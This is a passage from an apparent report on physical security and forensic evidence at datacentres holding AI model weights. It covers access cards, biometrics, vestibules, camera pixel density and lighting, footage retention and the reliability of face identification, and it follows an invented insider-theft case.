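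Many older cards are also easy to copy. *Surveying the security of access systems in Uppsala, Sweden* (Přeučil and Novotný, 2023) notes published attacks against every generation of MIFARE Classic, a widely used card family, and calls copying a MIFARE Ultralight card trivial. 125 kHz proximity cards have long had the same weakness. Replacement is slow. The lock maker Salto Systems first alerted customers to problems with MIFARE Classic in 2008, and its *RFID Credentials Security Advisory* (2024) was still urging them to move to the stronger MIFARE DESFire.

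A site that issues better cards is still vulnerable if its readers accept old ones. IPVM's *HID Standard Profile Makes 13.56 MHz SE / Seos As Vulnerable* (2023) describes this weakness in most readers from HID, a large manufacturer. HID told IPVM, a trade publication, that it knew of no security incidents involving the weakness, and it recommended switching off unused older card types. After a theft, investigators should find out which card types the reader accepted at the time, since the log may show only the card's number and not its type.

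A stronger card contains a private key that never leaves it. NIST's *Personal Identity Verification (PIV)*, the US federal standard FIPS 201-3, describes how a door reader can check that a card has the key. The reader obtains the card's certificate, a signed statement from the issuer that contains the matching public key. The system checks that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer and has neither expired nor been revoked. It then sends the card a string of data, called a challenge, which the card signs with its private key. The system verifies the signature with the public key and looks up the cardholder's permissions. A copied card may contain the certificate, but it cannot produce the signature without the private key.

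Even a correct signature does not quite prove that the card was at the door. GCSB's *Card Access Control Systems* describes relay attacks, in which rogue equipment activates a card that is somewhere else without its owner noticing. The defence is to measure the card's distance from the reader, but few systems do this.

The federal standard rates how confident a door operator can be in the cardholder's identity after each kind of check. It no longer allows checks that rely on a number alone, which the older facility guidelines rated as giving little or no confidence.

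| Check at the door | How someone else could still appear as the owner | NIST's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Card transmits a number | Copied, borrowed or stolen card | Little or none; withdrawn |
| Guard looks at the card | Forged card or careless inspection | Little or none; being phased out |
| Card answers a challenge | Borrowed or stolen card | Some |
| Card answers a challenge, plus PIN | Borrowed card and shared PIN | High |
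| PIN plus fingerprint, face or iris, unattended | False match or fake body feature | Medium |
| The same check with an attendant | False match or dishonest attendant | High |
| Fingerprint compared inside the card | False match or fake fingerprint | High |

NIST rates a card and PIN above an unattended fingerprint check that also needs a PIN. It counts the fingerprint check as only one factor because the reader verifies the issuer's signature on the stored print but does not challenge the card's private key. That rating makes sense for keeping out forged cards, but for insider theft the order should arguably be reversed. Koller could not lend a colleague her finger, but she could lend her card and PIN, much as prosecutors said Linwei Ding had a colleague scan his Google badge.

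The strongest arrangement combines the card challenge with the PIN and the fingerprint. NIST's facility guidelines call for one factor in areas open to all staff, two in areas restricted to a group or role, and three in areas that people may enter only with individual authorisation. A hall containing model weights fits the last description. A site may spread the factors over successive doors, such as a card at the outer door and a fingerprint at the inner one, but only if it prevents tailgating or checks that the same person recently passed the outer door. Investigators then need the logs from both doors to show that all the checks took place.

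A lost card can remain usable after its owner reports it. NIST lets sites store a list of each card's status and recommends updating it at least every 24 hours. If Koller reports her card lost at 9 a.m. and the list updates at midnight, the card may work for another 15 hours unless someone removes it from the site's own access list. The log should therefore record when a cancellation reached each door.

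### Biometric errors

A biometric reader turns a fingerprint or face into a template, a compact numerical description, and compares it with a stored one. It reports a match if their similarity exceeds a set threshold. The false match rate is how often the system matches two different people. The false non-match rate is how often it fails to match a person to their own stored template. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a supplier's figure for one is of little use without the other.

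Suppose 500 staff are enrolled and the false match rate is 1 in 10,000. If a stranger presents Koller's card and a finger, the reader compares the finger only with Koller's template, and the chance of a false match is 0.01 percent. Some doors instead require no card and search all 500 templates for a match. The chance that the stranger matches at least one is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

That is about 5 percent, or nearly 500 times the risk when the system checks only one claimed identity. If the door allows three tries and their errors are independent, the chance rises to about 14 percent. Repeated tries with the same finger tend to give similar results, so the true increase would probably be smaller.

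How much this weakens the evidence against Koller depends on why investigators suspect her. The chance that a stranger matches her in particular is still only 1 in 10,000, so if her account had already made her a suspect, an accidental match at the door would be very unlikely. But if investigators start with the door log and pursue whoever it lists, a stranger had a 5 percent chance of being logged under an innocent person's name.

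The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for everyone, but a face system may confuse relatives who look alike far more often than its average rate suggests. The published rate also covers only accidental matches, so it doesn't measure how well a reader detects a deliberate fake. An attendant can help detect fakes, which is presumably why NIST rates the supervised check higher.

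If each of the 500 staff passes four biometric doors a day and the false non-match rate is 2 percent, the doors wrongly reject staff 40 times a day. Colleagues then start holding doors open for each other, or a guard lets people through by hand. Technicians with dusty or cut fingers may be rejected more often than the volunteers in a supplier's test. Some people have no usable fingerprints, and NIST recommends that they use a card and PIN instead. The log should show when someone used a card and PIN, because they provide weaker evidence of who entered.

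Sites can check faces instead of fingerprints, and NIST has extended the use of facial images for checking federal cards. Sites can also choose cards that compare the fingerprint on the card itself and never release the template, which helps where privacy law restricts biometric records.

### Vestibules and tailgating sensors

A perfect fingerprint check identifies the person who gave the fingerprint, but it doesn't identify or stop a colleague who walks in behind them. An entry vestibule is designed to stop this by using two doors and checking that only one person is between them. Koller opens the outer door with her card, it closes behind her, and a sensor checks that she is alone. She then gives her fingerprint and the inner door opens. If the sensor detects a second person, the inner door stays shut. A guard can check for a second person instead of a sensor.

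The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* combines interlocking doors with multi-factor checks and anti-tailgating sensors. It credits vestibules with preventing both tailgating and credential sharing, but preventing sharing depends on the biometric check, because a person alone can walk through a vestibule with a borrowed card and PIN.

Vestibule sensors may weigh the person, count interruptions in light beams or measure shapes from above. All of them have trouble with ordinary datacentre work. A toolbox changes someone's weight, and a trolley of servers may look like a second person. Operators often provide a wider goods door for equipment, which needs its own supervision. Vestibules are also slow. At 15 seconds per person, a shift of 60 people takes 15 minutes to get through one, which tempts staff to keep both doors open at shift change.

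Fire safety creates another gap, because people must be able to get out in an emergency. Depending on the design, a fire alarm may release the interlock and let a crowd leave without presenting cards. If an alarm sounded on the night of a theft, investigators should treat entry and exit records from around that time with caution.

Independent measurements of how often people tailgate, or how often sensors miss them, are hard to find. Manufacturers advertise detection rates, but these generally come from their own tests, in which they choose the walking speeds, clothing and loads. A detection rate is also incomplete without a false alarm rate. In a hypothetical example, a site has 2,000 entries a day, of which 10 involve tailgating. Its sensors detect 90 percent of the tailgaters and raise false alarms on 1 percent of the other entries. Guards would receive about 29 alarms a day, about 20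 of them false, and the sensors would miss one tailgater.

Guards who find that two in three tailgating alarms are false will soon stop hurrying to the door. The alarms are still useful as records, because if the system saves each one with the matching footage, an investigator can review the handful from the night in question in a few minutes. A vestibule can also keep tailgaters out, which a sensor at an open doorway cannot.

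### Anti-passback and counting people

Anti-passback is a rule that a card used to enter an area cannot be used to enter again until it has been used to leave. It is meant to prevent someone from going in and handing their card back to a friend to use. A strict version keeps the door shut, while a lenient one opens it and records the violation. Both need card readers at the exits.

The rule can also expose tailgating after the fact. Suppose a technician, Jonas Weber, follows Koller into the hall without using his card, then presents it to leave. The system has no record of his entry, so it can flag the exit under his name. If he also follows someone out, the system records nothing of his visit. NIST recommends a related check for nested areas, in which an inner door opens only to people recently admitted through the outer door. This check needs no exit reader, though NIST notes that rigorous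 versions have historically required both exit tracking and devices that admit one person at a time.

With readers on both sides of the door, the system can keep an occupancy count by adding one for each entry and subtracting one for each exit. Tailgating makes this count wrong. When Koller enters on her card and Weber follows her in, the count is one although two people are inside. If the lenient rule lets Weber leave on his own card, the count falls to zero and the system shows an empty hall while Koller is still there. Overhead sensors that count bodies are a useful check, but they also miscount. Guards need to correct errors by checking who is in the room, and the log should record who made each correction.

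The controller can support two-person integrity by counting occupants. It can require two different cards before unlocking an empty hall and raise an alarm when the count falls to one. This would have drawn attention to the single card on Koller's Sunday visit. But one person carrying two cards can satisfy a rule that only counts cards, so the site should also identify each person biometrically or count people in a vestibule. In a hall 100 metres long, two people can satisfy the count while working out of sight of each other. If the rule is meant to stop anyone from being alone with the weights, somebody has to check that the pair stay together.

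### Visitors and escorts

The log often records visitors' movements only under their escort's name, because the escort opens each door with their own card and the visitor follows, which is permitted tailgating. The site can give visitors cards that unlock nothing but that visitors must present at every reader after the escort's card. The log then shows both people's routes, and the occupancy count remains correct.

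The visitor record should also name the escort and the equipment the visitor worked on. A long visit may involve several escorts, so the record needs the time of each handover. Otherwise an investigator may find that two employees each thought the other was watching the visitor at the time in question. The number of visitors per escort also matters, because one person can't watch five electricians in different aisles, even if the log shows an escort for all of them.

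Employees who forget their cards create a similar problem. Reception may give them a temporary card, which appears in the door log as something like "Temp 17". If reception doesn't record who received it, the log identifies only the card, not the person using it. Several people may use the same card within a week, so the record must also include when each of them returned it.

### Locks on individual racks

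Entry records from the hall door narrow the suspects to people who were inside, perhaps 30 technicians on a busy day. An electronic lock on each rack can narrow them further by recording which credentials opened it. If a drive disappears from a storage rack between two inspections and only three people's cards opened that rack in the meantime, investigators have a much shorter list of suspects.

Racks need protection on every side, because technicians often work from the back, and someone can bypass a lock on the front door by opening the rear or removing a side panel. Sensors on the doors and panels can detect this. The site should also control the mechanical keys that open the racks when the electronics fail, since one key may fit hundreds of racks and leave no record of its use. A key cabinet can record who took each key, though not where they used it.

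A large site might have thousands of racks, and fitting a lock to each would be costly. Storage arrays and the machines that hold decryption keys should come first. Accelerators also need protection, but locking entire rows or cages may be enough where technicians replace parts all day. However, a row lock records only that someone opened the row, and a technician sent to repair one server can reach the others in the row.

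Rack records are most useful when the site links them to repair orders. If Weber has an order to replace a fan in rack 41 but his card also opens rack 42, which nobody had reported as faulty, the mismatch is easy to spot. He may have opened the wrong door by mistake, and a supervisor who asks him the next morning will probably get a better answer than an investigator who asks four months later.

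## Placing and lighting cameras so that faces can be identified

If Jonas Weber's card opens a rack he had no order to repair and he denies being there, investigators need a picture of whoever used the card. A camera in the same aisle may not show that person's face clearly enough to recognise. The result depends on how much detail the camera captures at the distance of the rack, its angle to the person's face and how much light reaches the face.

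### Pixel density

A digital image is a grid of coloured dots called pixels, and pixel density is the number of pixels that cover one metre of the scene at the subject's distance. A 4K camera produces an image 3,840 pixels wide. If that image covers a scene 15.4 metres wide, the density is 3,840 ÷ 15.4, or about 250 pixels per metre. A face is about 16 centimetres wide, so it would be about 40 pixels across.

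The distance at which a camera reaches this density depends on its lens. At a distance d, a lens with a horizontal angle of view θ takes in a scene of width:

W = 2d × tan(θ/2)

For a 60-degree lens, the scene's width W is about 1.15 times the distance d from the camera, so the scene is 15.4 metres wide at about 13 metres. A person at that distance appears at 250 pixels per metre, which rises to 500 at half the distance and falls to 125 at twice the distance. A contract that requires 250 pixels per metre must therefore specify where, such as at the threshold of the hall door.

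### What the 2025 standard changed

The usual reference for pixel density is IEC 62676-4, the international guidelines for video surveillance. The 2014 edition recommended 125 pixels per metre for recognising someone the viewer already knows and 250 for identifying a stranger. Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2014* (2026) converts these to 20 and 40 pixels across the face.

In Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025), Michael Meissner, who led the revision of the standard, explains that the old figure came from analogue television and assumed that a viewer can clearly identify a person who fills the height of the screen. The numbers roughly fit. A European analogue picture has 576 lines, and engineers multiplied by about 0.7 to allow for detail lost between the lines. Spreading the remaining 403 lines over a person 1.6 metres tall gives about 250 per metre. The 2014 edition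 claimed that this density allowed identification "beyond reasonable doubt", but police image experts told the standard's drafters that this was impossible.

IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025) replaces the six old pixel densities with seven new ones. The descriptions below follow Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2026).

| Grade | Pixels per metre | Pixels across a face | What a viewer can do | Width a 4K image can cover |
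|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | 3 | Tell whether something is moving | 192 m |
| Outline | 40 | 6 | See its outline and direction | 96 m |
| Discern | 80 | 12 | Tell a person from a vehicle or animal | 48 m |
| Perceive | 125 | 20 | Follow movements, without personal characteristics | 31 m |
| Characterise | 250 | 40 | Describe the type of person, gait and behaviour | 15.4 m |
| Validate | 500 | 80 | Verify a known person | 7.7 m |
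| Scrutinise | 1,500 | 240 | Establish identity with high certainty | 2.6 m |

The 2014 edition of the standard rated 250 pixels per metre as enough to identify a stranger, but the current edition rates it as enough only to describe one. Verifying a known person now requires four times that density, and establishing a stranger's identity requires six times. Covering the same scene at six times the density takes 36 times as many pixels, because the pixel count rises sixfold in both width and height.

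Meissner derives the Scrutinise grade from the quality of passport photographs. He also reports that 500 pixels per metre is enough for most face recognition software, but Axis applies the grades only to human viewers and wants separate definitions for software. A company that plans to use such software should ask the supplier what pixel density it needs and test it on site, since a higher density reduces matching errors but does not eliminate them.

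Both editions are still in use. As of April 2026, the preset grades in Axis' site-planning tool followed the 2014 edition, and designers had to enter the newer edition's pixel densities by hand. An operator could therefore promise "identification" under IEC 62676-4 and install cameras that meet only the newer edition's Characterise grade. The contract should state both the pixels per metre and the year of the standard.

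British guidance has long specified how much of the screen's height a person must fill. *CCTV for CNI Perimeter Security guidance* (2017), from CPNI, the agency that became NPSA, sets this at 10 percent for a guard to detect a person, 50 percent for recognition and 100 percent for identification. This measure suits guards watching live screens, but it is a poor specification for recordings because the detail captured also depends on the camera system's resolution. A person 1.7 metres tall who fills the picture's height appears at about 340 pixels per metre on an analogue system, 635 in high definition and 1,270 in 4K. IEC removed its table of equivalent screen heights from the 2025 edition.

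### Height, angle and lens

A camera can meet the required pixel density and still record mostly the tops of heads. Suppose a camera hangs 2.6 metres above the floor and a person's face is at 1.6 metres. When the person is 1 metre away horizontally, the camera looks down at 45 degrees, and hair or the peak of a cap may hide the eyes. At 3.7 metres the angle is about 15 degrees, which is the steepest that still shows a face well, according to a common rule of thumb.

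The best place for a door camera is on a wall or ceiling a few metres beyond the door, facing the people who come through. At 3.7 metres, a 4K camera with a 60-degree lens gives about 860 pixels per metre, well above the Validate grade. A narrower lens of about 37 degrees reaches the Scrutinise grade over a scene 2.6 metres wide, which is enough for a single door. Covering a whole hall at that grade would take far too many cameras.

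The camera in Dunton's example, mounted 5.5 metres up a wall, fails whichever way the installer aims it. Four metres from the wall, it looks down on faces at about 44 degrees. The angle does not fall to 15 degrees until faces are about 15 metres away, where a 4K camera with a 60-degree lens gives roughly 220 pixels per metre. A narrower lens would give enough pixels per metre, but the camera would then cover only a small patch of floor far from the wall.

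The calculation also assumes that the lens is as sharp as the sensor. If it is not, the camera spreads each fine detail over several pixels, so the image has enough pixels but too little detail. Very wide lenses also distort faces near the edge of the picture. Axis recommends buying cameras that the vendor has tested together with the lens, which is sensible advice, though Axis sells such cameras. It also acknowledges that meeting the recommended pixel density does not guarantee that faces can be identified, and that a camera below it may still be adequate.

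Playing footage back at the wrong aspect ratio can make a face look wider or narrower than it is, so the College of Policing's *CCTV* guidance warns against changing the ratio.

CPNI prefers fixed cameras to ones that pan, tilt and zoom, because an operator who turns a movable camera towards one event stops recording another. It also wants neighbouring views to overlap and each camera to be visible from another. Inside a hall, a taller rack or a new cable tray can later block a camera's view. The 2025 standard introduces on-site visual checks for such changes, and a logbook of faults and alterations that the operator keeps for the life of the system. After a theft, investigators can use the logbook to help explain why a camera showed only the side of a cabinet.

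### Light on the face

Illuminance is the amount of light that falls on a surface, measured in lux. Lighting engineers usually measure it with an upward-facing meter on the floor or a desk. That reading is a poor guide to how well faces are lit, because a row of ceiling lamps can light the floor of an aisle brightly while leaving people's eyes in shadow.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Security Lighting Considerations Guide* (2020), which covers exterior lighting at government sites, recommends measuring light with the meter 1.5 metres above the ground and pointed towards the camera. Areas under video surveillance should average at least 20 lux measured this way, and the darkest point should have at least a third of the average. The Institution of Lighting Professionals' *Lighting Against Crime* (2025) likewise recommends measuring light on upright surfaces where people need to recognise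 faces.

Recommended lighting levels vary widely, partly because they serve different purposes. Electrical Business' *Consider lighting for both occupants and security systems* cites a guideline of 5 to 8 lux for recognising faces and reading body language, from the Illuminating Engineering Society, an American professional body. Thorlux's *Illumination Levels* reproduces figures from a British lighting handbook. Electrical Contractor's *All Data Centers and Light* describes the levels in TIA-942, a datacentre standard.

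| Place | Recommended light | Where it is measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter fence | At least 3 lux, or 5 lux when new | Both sides of the fence | CPNI |
| Public spaces | 5 to 8 lux | On upright surfaces | Electrical Business |
| Outdoor areas with cameras | 20 lux on average | At head height, towards the camera | RCMP |
| Gatehouse | 100 lux, with 25 lux for the driver | On the ground; upright at driver level | Thorlux |
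| Indoor car park | 65 lux, with 50 lux for faces | On the ground; at head height, towards the observer | RCMP |
| Stairwell or lift lobby | 100 lux | On the ground | RCMP |
| Datacentre hall during work | 500 lux, with 200 lux for equipment | On work surfaces; upright at the racks | Electrical Contractor |

The RCMP acknowledges that many cameras can produce colour images in less than 20 lux. It chose 20 lux to keep exposures short, so that moving people do not blur.

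Lighting that shows colours accurately helps investigators follow someone by their clothes. Colour rendering measures this accuracy on a scale that goes up to 100. The Institution of Lighting Professionals puts old orange sodium lamps at about 25 and treats 80 as the minimum for outdoor lighting. Under sodium lamps, a blue jacket and a green one may look the same.

### Motion blur

A camera gathers light for a short time to make each image, and anything that moves during this exposure smears. At a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, a person crossing the view moves 5 centimetres during an exposure of 1/30 of a second. At 250 pixels per metre, a face is about 40 pixels wide and the smear is about 12 pixels, enough to merge the eyes with the nose. An exposure of 1/250 of a second cuts the smear to 6 millimetres, or 1.5 pixels.

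Increasing the resolution does not reduce motion blur. At 1,500 pixels per metre, the slower exposure blurs the face across 75 pixels, which is still 5 centimetres.

Having people walk towards the camera helps much more. A person who walks straight towards a camera 6.7 metres away also moves 5 centimetres during the longer exposure, but this only enlarges their face in the image by less than one pixel in 80. This is another reason to film doors face-on rather than from the side. A high camera loses part of the advantage, because people who approach it also move down the picture.

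Shorter exposures need more light. Suppose a camera produces a clean image at 20 lux with an exposure of 1/30 of a second. At 1/250 of a second it collects about an eighth as much light, so it would need around 170 lux for the same result. That is close to the 200 lux TIA-942 recommends at the racks while people are working, but far above the level in most other places in the table. A lens with a wider opening would let in more light. Amplifying the signal also brightens the picture, but it adds speckled noise that can hide small facial features.

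Many cameras lengthen the exposure automatically as the light fades, which can blur the faces of people who are moving. An installer who checks the image in an empty corridor can miss this because nothing is moving. The specification should therefore set a maximum exposure time, and someone should test the camera by walking through the scene under the dimmest lighting it will have.

The frame rate, or number of images per second, is set separately. A person crossing the 2.6-metre width of a Scrutinise view at walking pace is in the picture for about 1.7 seconds. Five frames per second would give eight or nine images, and the person might be blinking or looking down in several of them. The 2025 standard has new tables for choosing the number of frames based on how fast people or vehicles move.

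### Backlit doors and glare

When someone enters from a bright place, most of the light is behind them and the face turned towards the camera is dark. The camera sets its exposure for the whole picture, so the person becomes a silhouette. The RCMP recommends taking a second reading with the light meter facing away from the camera, and keeping the light behind the person less than four times as bright as the light in front.

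Backlighting is an obvious problem at a glass entrance in daylight, but it can also happen deep inside a datacentre. If an unused hall is lit at 10 lux and the corridor behind the door at 200, the corridor is 20 times as bright as the hall when the door opens. The camera facing the door then has the worst light just when it needs a clear picture of the person's face.

The simplest solution is to put more light on the inside of the door, or less in the corridor. Many cameras also have a wide dynamic range setting, which combines a short exposure for the bright areas with a longer one for the dark areas. This works well for still scenes, but a person walking through the doorway may move between the two exposures, leaving a double edge around the face.

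To reduce glare, the RCMP recommends mounting lamps above and behind the camera so that they do not shine into the lens. In a machine hall, polished floors and metal rack doors can also reflect light into the lens, and this glare may only become visible once the racks are installed.

Some lamps also flicker. The RCMP warns that lamps using an electric arc to produce light flash 120 times a second on North American mains power, which can make the video pulse. Short exposures would make the pulsing worse, because some would fall between flashes. LED lamps with suitable power supplies avoid this problem.

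### Halls that go dark when empty

Datacentres often dim the lights in empty halls to save energy. TIA-942 provides for three lighting levels. The lowest gives cameras just enough light to work while the hall is empty. Motion sensors trigger the second when somebody enters, and according to Data Centre Review's *DCR March 2020* (2020), this level should let people move safely and be recognisable on camera. The third is for work on the equipment.

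The RCMP notes that cameras can take several seconds to switch from night to day mode, so a camera may not be ready when the lights come on. In four seconds, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 6 metres and may have passed the door camera. An entry vestibule can solve this cheaply. If the outer door switches on the hall lights, the camera has time to adjust while the person scans a fingerprint at the inner door. At an ordinary door, the site can keep a small area around the threshold lit at all times.

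To see in the dark, many security cameras have infrared lamps, whose light people can barely see. CPNI notes that ordinary colour cameras do not respond to infrared, so a site needs cameras that switch between day and night modes. The picture in night mode is black and white. According to the RCMP, materials can reflect infrared very differently from visible light, and there is no intuitive way to predict from a garment's colour how bright it will look in infrared.

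In the invented case, a camera above the aisle shows one person in a dark jacket. If the camera recorded in infrared, the jacket might have been pale blue. Investigators who searched Maria Koller's locker for a black jacket could then wrongly conclude that she was not there. They can check whether her jacket looks dark in infrared by filming it with the same camera in night mode.

Infrared comes to focus at a slightly different point from visible light, so a lens focused in daylight may give a blurred image under infrared lamps at night. The RCMP recommends lamps with a wavelength of 850 nanometres rather than 950, because they shift the focus less and most cameras are more sensitive to them. For faces at an indoor door, ordinary white light is better than either, since there is rarely a reason to hide the lighting from staff.

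A power cut can also darken a hall. In its guide *How to*, the lighting manufacturer DW Windsor puts emergency lighting at 0.5 lux, which it considers much too low for video. The RCMP recommends backup power for security lighting as well as for cameras. Datacentres already have large backup supplies for their computers, so the designer mainly has to make sure the lamps at the doors are connected to those supplies.

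### The views an investigation needs

CPNI's guidance covers perimeters and the RCMP's covers outdoor lighting, so neither deals with aisles or racks. A datacentre has to choose its indoor camera views based on the questions an investigator will ask. The table applies the 2025 grades to those views.

| View | What the footage should show | Suitable grade |
|---|---|---|
| Each door, face-on, in both directions | The face of everyone who enters or leaves | Scrutinise |
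| Each aisle | An unbroken path from the door to the rack | Characterise |
| Front and rear of sensitive racks | Which rack is open and what the person's hands are doing | Validate |
| Workstations inside the hall | Who is sitting at each one | Validate |
| Media stores | The face of each visitor and the items they take | Scrutinise at the door, Validate at the shelves |
| Loading bays and goods doors | Who moves equipment out | Validate |

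The plan relies on capturing each person's face clearly once, at the door, and then following that person from camera to camera. If the door camera shows Koller's face at 01:52 and the aisle cameras show the same figure walking to the workstation in cage B, the aisle images don't need to show her face. This is much cheaper than filming every aisle at 1,500 pixels per metre.

Investigators who follow a person from camera to camera can lose track of them at a single gap in coverage. For example, two technicians in identical company jackets may walk behind a row of racks and come out in the opposite order. Overlapping views reduce the problem, as does a second clear view of each face inside the hall, for instance at the entrance to each cage.

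An aisle camera needs a narrow lens. A 4K camera with a 60-degree lens at one end of a 20-metre aisle gives only about 166 pixels per metre at the far end. A 20-degree lens gives about 540 there, but it misses people close to the camera. A second camera at the opposite end covers this blind area and shows the faces of people walking away from the first.

Neither camera can reliably show a technician's hands, because the technician's body may block the view. A camera above the aisle is better for storage arrays and the machines that hold decryption keys. At 500 pixels per metre, a common type of drive, 7 centimetres wide, is about 35 pixels across, which is enough to show that someone has removed it. The rear of the equipment needs a separate camera, which may be difficult to place where panels enclose the aisle to contain hot air.

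A media store holds backup tapes, spare drives and failed drives waiting for destruction. Footage of the store should show who took an item but will seldom show which one, because a serial number printed 3 millimetres high would be only 4 or 5 pixels tall even at Scrutinise density. Staff should therefore scan each item under the camera when they take it, so that there is a record of which item the person in the footage took.

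Installers should also check the picture for keypads and computer screens. Sharp footage of these could reveal PINs and passwords, making the video archive worth stealing. Moving the camera slightly to one side, or blanking part of the image, usually removes the risk while keeping the face visible.

### Storage

A hall with 30 aisles and 8 doors needs 76 cameras if each aisle has a camera at each end and each door has one facing each way. Two such halls, with extra views of storage racks and loading bays, would need about 200.

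A 4K camera might typically record at 8 megabits per second. Two hundred cameras then produce 1,600 megabits, or 200 megabytes, every second. That is 17.3 terabytes a day and about 1,600 terabytes over 90 days, before allowing for spare copies.

At 8 megabits per second and 15 frames per second, each 4K image must be compressed to about 67 kilobytes, less than a three-hundredth of its original size. This works because most of a hall does not change between frames, which leaves most of the data for whatever moves. But if the camera keeps its data rate constant, a crowd at shift change has to share the same amount of data, and each face becomes less distinct. Letting the rate rise with movement avoids this but makes storage needs harder to predict.

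Recorders that start only when something moves save a lot of storage in empty halls, but missing footage could mean either that nobody was there or that the system did not detect someone who was. Recording continuously at a low frame rate, with a higher rate during movement, leaves fewer gaps.

Some recorders save space by compressing old footage further. CPNI warns that an operator may not notice the loss of quality until investigators need the footage, and it recommends checking recordings after a minute, an hour, a day, a week and a month. A site that keeps footage for six months should add a check near the end of that period. The National Business Crime Centre's *UK Police Requirements for CCTV Systems* also rejects reducing video quality to extend storage time.

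### How long to keep footage

A month is a common starting point for how long to keep recordings. *Police requirements for CCTV systems*, British guidance for premises of all kinds, suggests that keeping them for more than 31 days may be useful in some circumstances. A month is reasonable for a shop, where staff usually learn of a robbery the same day, but it may be too short for an AI datacentre. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the company may have no reason to check the recordings within that time.

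Reliable figures on how long insider thefts stay undiscovered are hard to find, and any average would be too low because it would leave out thefts that nobody ever discovered. But the delay can be long. US prosecutors said that Linwei Ding began uploading Google's files in May 2022, and Google detected his activity only in December 2023. Footage kept for 90 days would have covered about the last sixth of that time. Hall cameras would have shown little of his theft, which took place over the network, but someone who carried a drive out of the building could go unnoticed for just as long.

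In the keystroke-recorder example, a six-month archive would have kept the footage of the technician's visit with ten weeks to spare. Six months is therefore a more sensible minimum than 90 days for a site that holds frontier weights, and a year is better if the law allows it.

Storing the footage costs little compared with the rest of the site. For the same 200 cameras, six months of footage takes about 3.1 petabytes and a year takes 6.3. At an assumed $100 per terabyte, including servers and spare disks, storing a year of footage would cost about $630,000. A campus with ten times as many cameras would spend $6.3 million, or 0.06 percent of the $10 billion in the earlier construction example. Privacy law is likely to limit how long footage is kept more than storage costs do.

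The site can also keep footage from some cameras longer than from others. Keeping footage from 40 door cameras for a year and from the other 160 cameras for 90 days would take about 2.5 petabytes of storage. Still images need far less space. With 2,000 entries a day, saving ten half-megabyte pictures of each one would take under 4 terabytes a year. Long after the video was deleted, an investigator could still use the pictures to compare the face at the door with the name in the log, though they would not show what people did inside.

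Once a company suspects a theft, it has to stop the recorder from deleting footage that is about to expire. *UK Police Requirements for CCTV v3.0* calls for a way to protect selected recordings from being overwritten. The company should start with the oldest footage, which may be hours from deletion and may show the thief visiting to prepare for the theft.

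## Naming a person from footage, alone or in a crowd

In the invented case, investigators have a few seconds of video of a person coming through the hall door at 01:52, and they want to know whether it is Maria Koller. They could show the clip to her colleagues, compare it themselves with her staff photograph, or have software compare the face with every photograph in the staff database. People are very good at recognising someone they know and much worse at matching a stranger to a photograph. The software's accuracy depends mostly on the picture it is given.

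### Recognising a colleague

Burton, Wilson and colleagues (1999), in *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*, used footage from a real security camera at the entrance to the University of Glasgow's psychology department. The camera hung 2.7 metres up on an inside wall, faced the door and recorded about four seconds of poor VHS video whenever someone came in or out. The researchers chose clips of 20 lecturers and recruited three groups of 20 viewers: students who had taken classes with all the lecturers, students from other departments, and police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service. Each viewer watched ten of the clips twice, then looked at good photographs of all 20 lecturers and rated, from 1 to 7, how sure they were that each had been in the clips.

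The lecturers' own students were very accurate and often used the ends of the scale. The other students gave only slightly higher ratings to the lecturers they had seen than to those they had not. The police officers did no better than the other students.

In a second experiment, 25 psychology students tried to name the people in three-second clips of ten lecturers and five visitors. The researchers covered the head in some clips, covered the body in others, and showed others as seven still frames, which made the person's walk hard to see. Hiding the body or the walk reduced accuracy a little, while hiding the head reduced it drastically. The students evidently recognised faces, although each face was only a few lines of video.

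The researchers' explanation is that people remember an unfamiliar face largely as a particular picture, with its lighting and angle. Someone who knows the face has a more abstract memory that still works when the picture changes. A later review, *Recognition of unfamiliar faces* by Hancock, Bruce and Burton, also concludes that people identify familiar faces very well even in very poor images but are bad at matching unfamiliar ones.

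A datacentre investigator should therefore value the opinion of Koller's regular shift partner above that of a detective who has never met her. But a guard who greets Koller twice a month may perform more like the students from other departments than like her shift partner, so investigators should ask each witness how often and how recently they have worked with her.

Expectation may also have helped the Glasgow students, who knew the footage came from their own department and would probably show local academics. Burton and colleagues point out that nobody had measured how much this helped, or whether the students would have recognised the same lecturers in a recording of a crime. In a theft inquiry, expectation could easily mislead witnesses. If the whole shift has heard that Koller's account copied the file, her colleagues will already have her name in mind when they watch the footage.

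The students in the second experiment correctly rejected 92 percent of the visitors, which means that they took a stranger for someone they knew in the other 8 percent. If ten colleagues watched a clip of an intruder and each made this mistake independently at the same rate, the chance that at least one of them would recognise somebody is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

The 8 percent includes clips where the head was hidden, so clear footage would probably produce fewer mistakes. Even so, an investigator who passes a clip around until somebody offers a name has a good chance of getting one, whether or not it is right.

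A safer approach is to show the clip to each colleague separately, before they hear who is under suspicion, and mix it with clips of other people from the same week. Investigators already know who appears in some of those clips, so they can check how reliably each colleague identifies people. They should write down each answer, and how sure the colleague was, before anyone discusses it.

### Matching a stranger to a photograph

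Outside investigators don't know Koller, so they have to compare the person in the footage with her photograph. Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999), in *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, tested how well people do this under good conditions. Viewers saw a face from high-quality video beside ten good photographs taken the same day. About 25 percent of answers were wrong even when the right person was always among the ten, the pose was the same and there was no time limit. A different angle or expression made viewers less accurate. Viewers who could replay short clips as often as they liked still got about 30 percent of answers wrong.

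In one of the experiments, half of the arrays did not contain the right person, and accuracy was also poor. This version is closer to a real investigation, because investigators may not have a photograph of the thief.

Training and experience do not necessarily make people better at matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at their desks in the Sydney passport office during a normal working day. Students, 34 in all, took turns coming to the desks, and a laptop showed the officer either the student's own photograph or that of the most similar-looking fellow student. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph showed the person at the desk. The officers wrongly rejected 6 percent of the genuine photographs and wrongly accepted 14 percent of the false ones.

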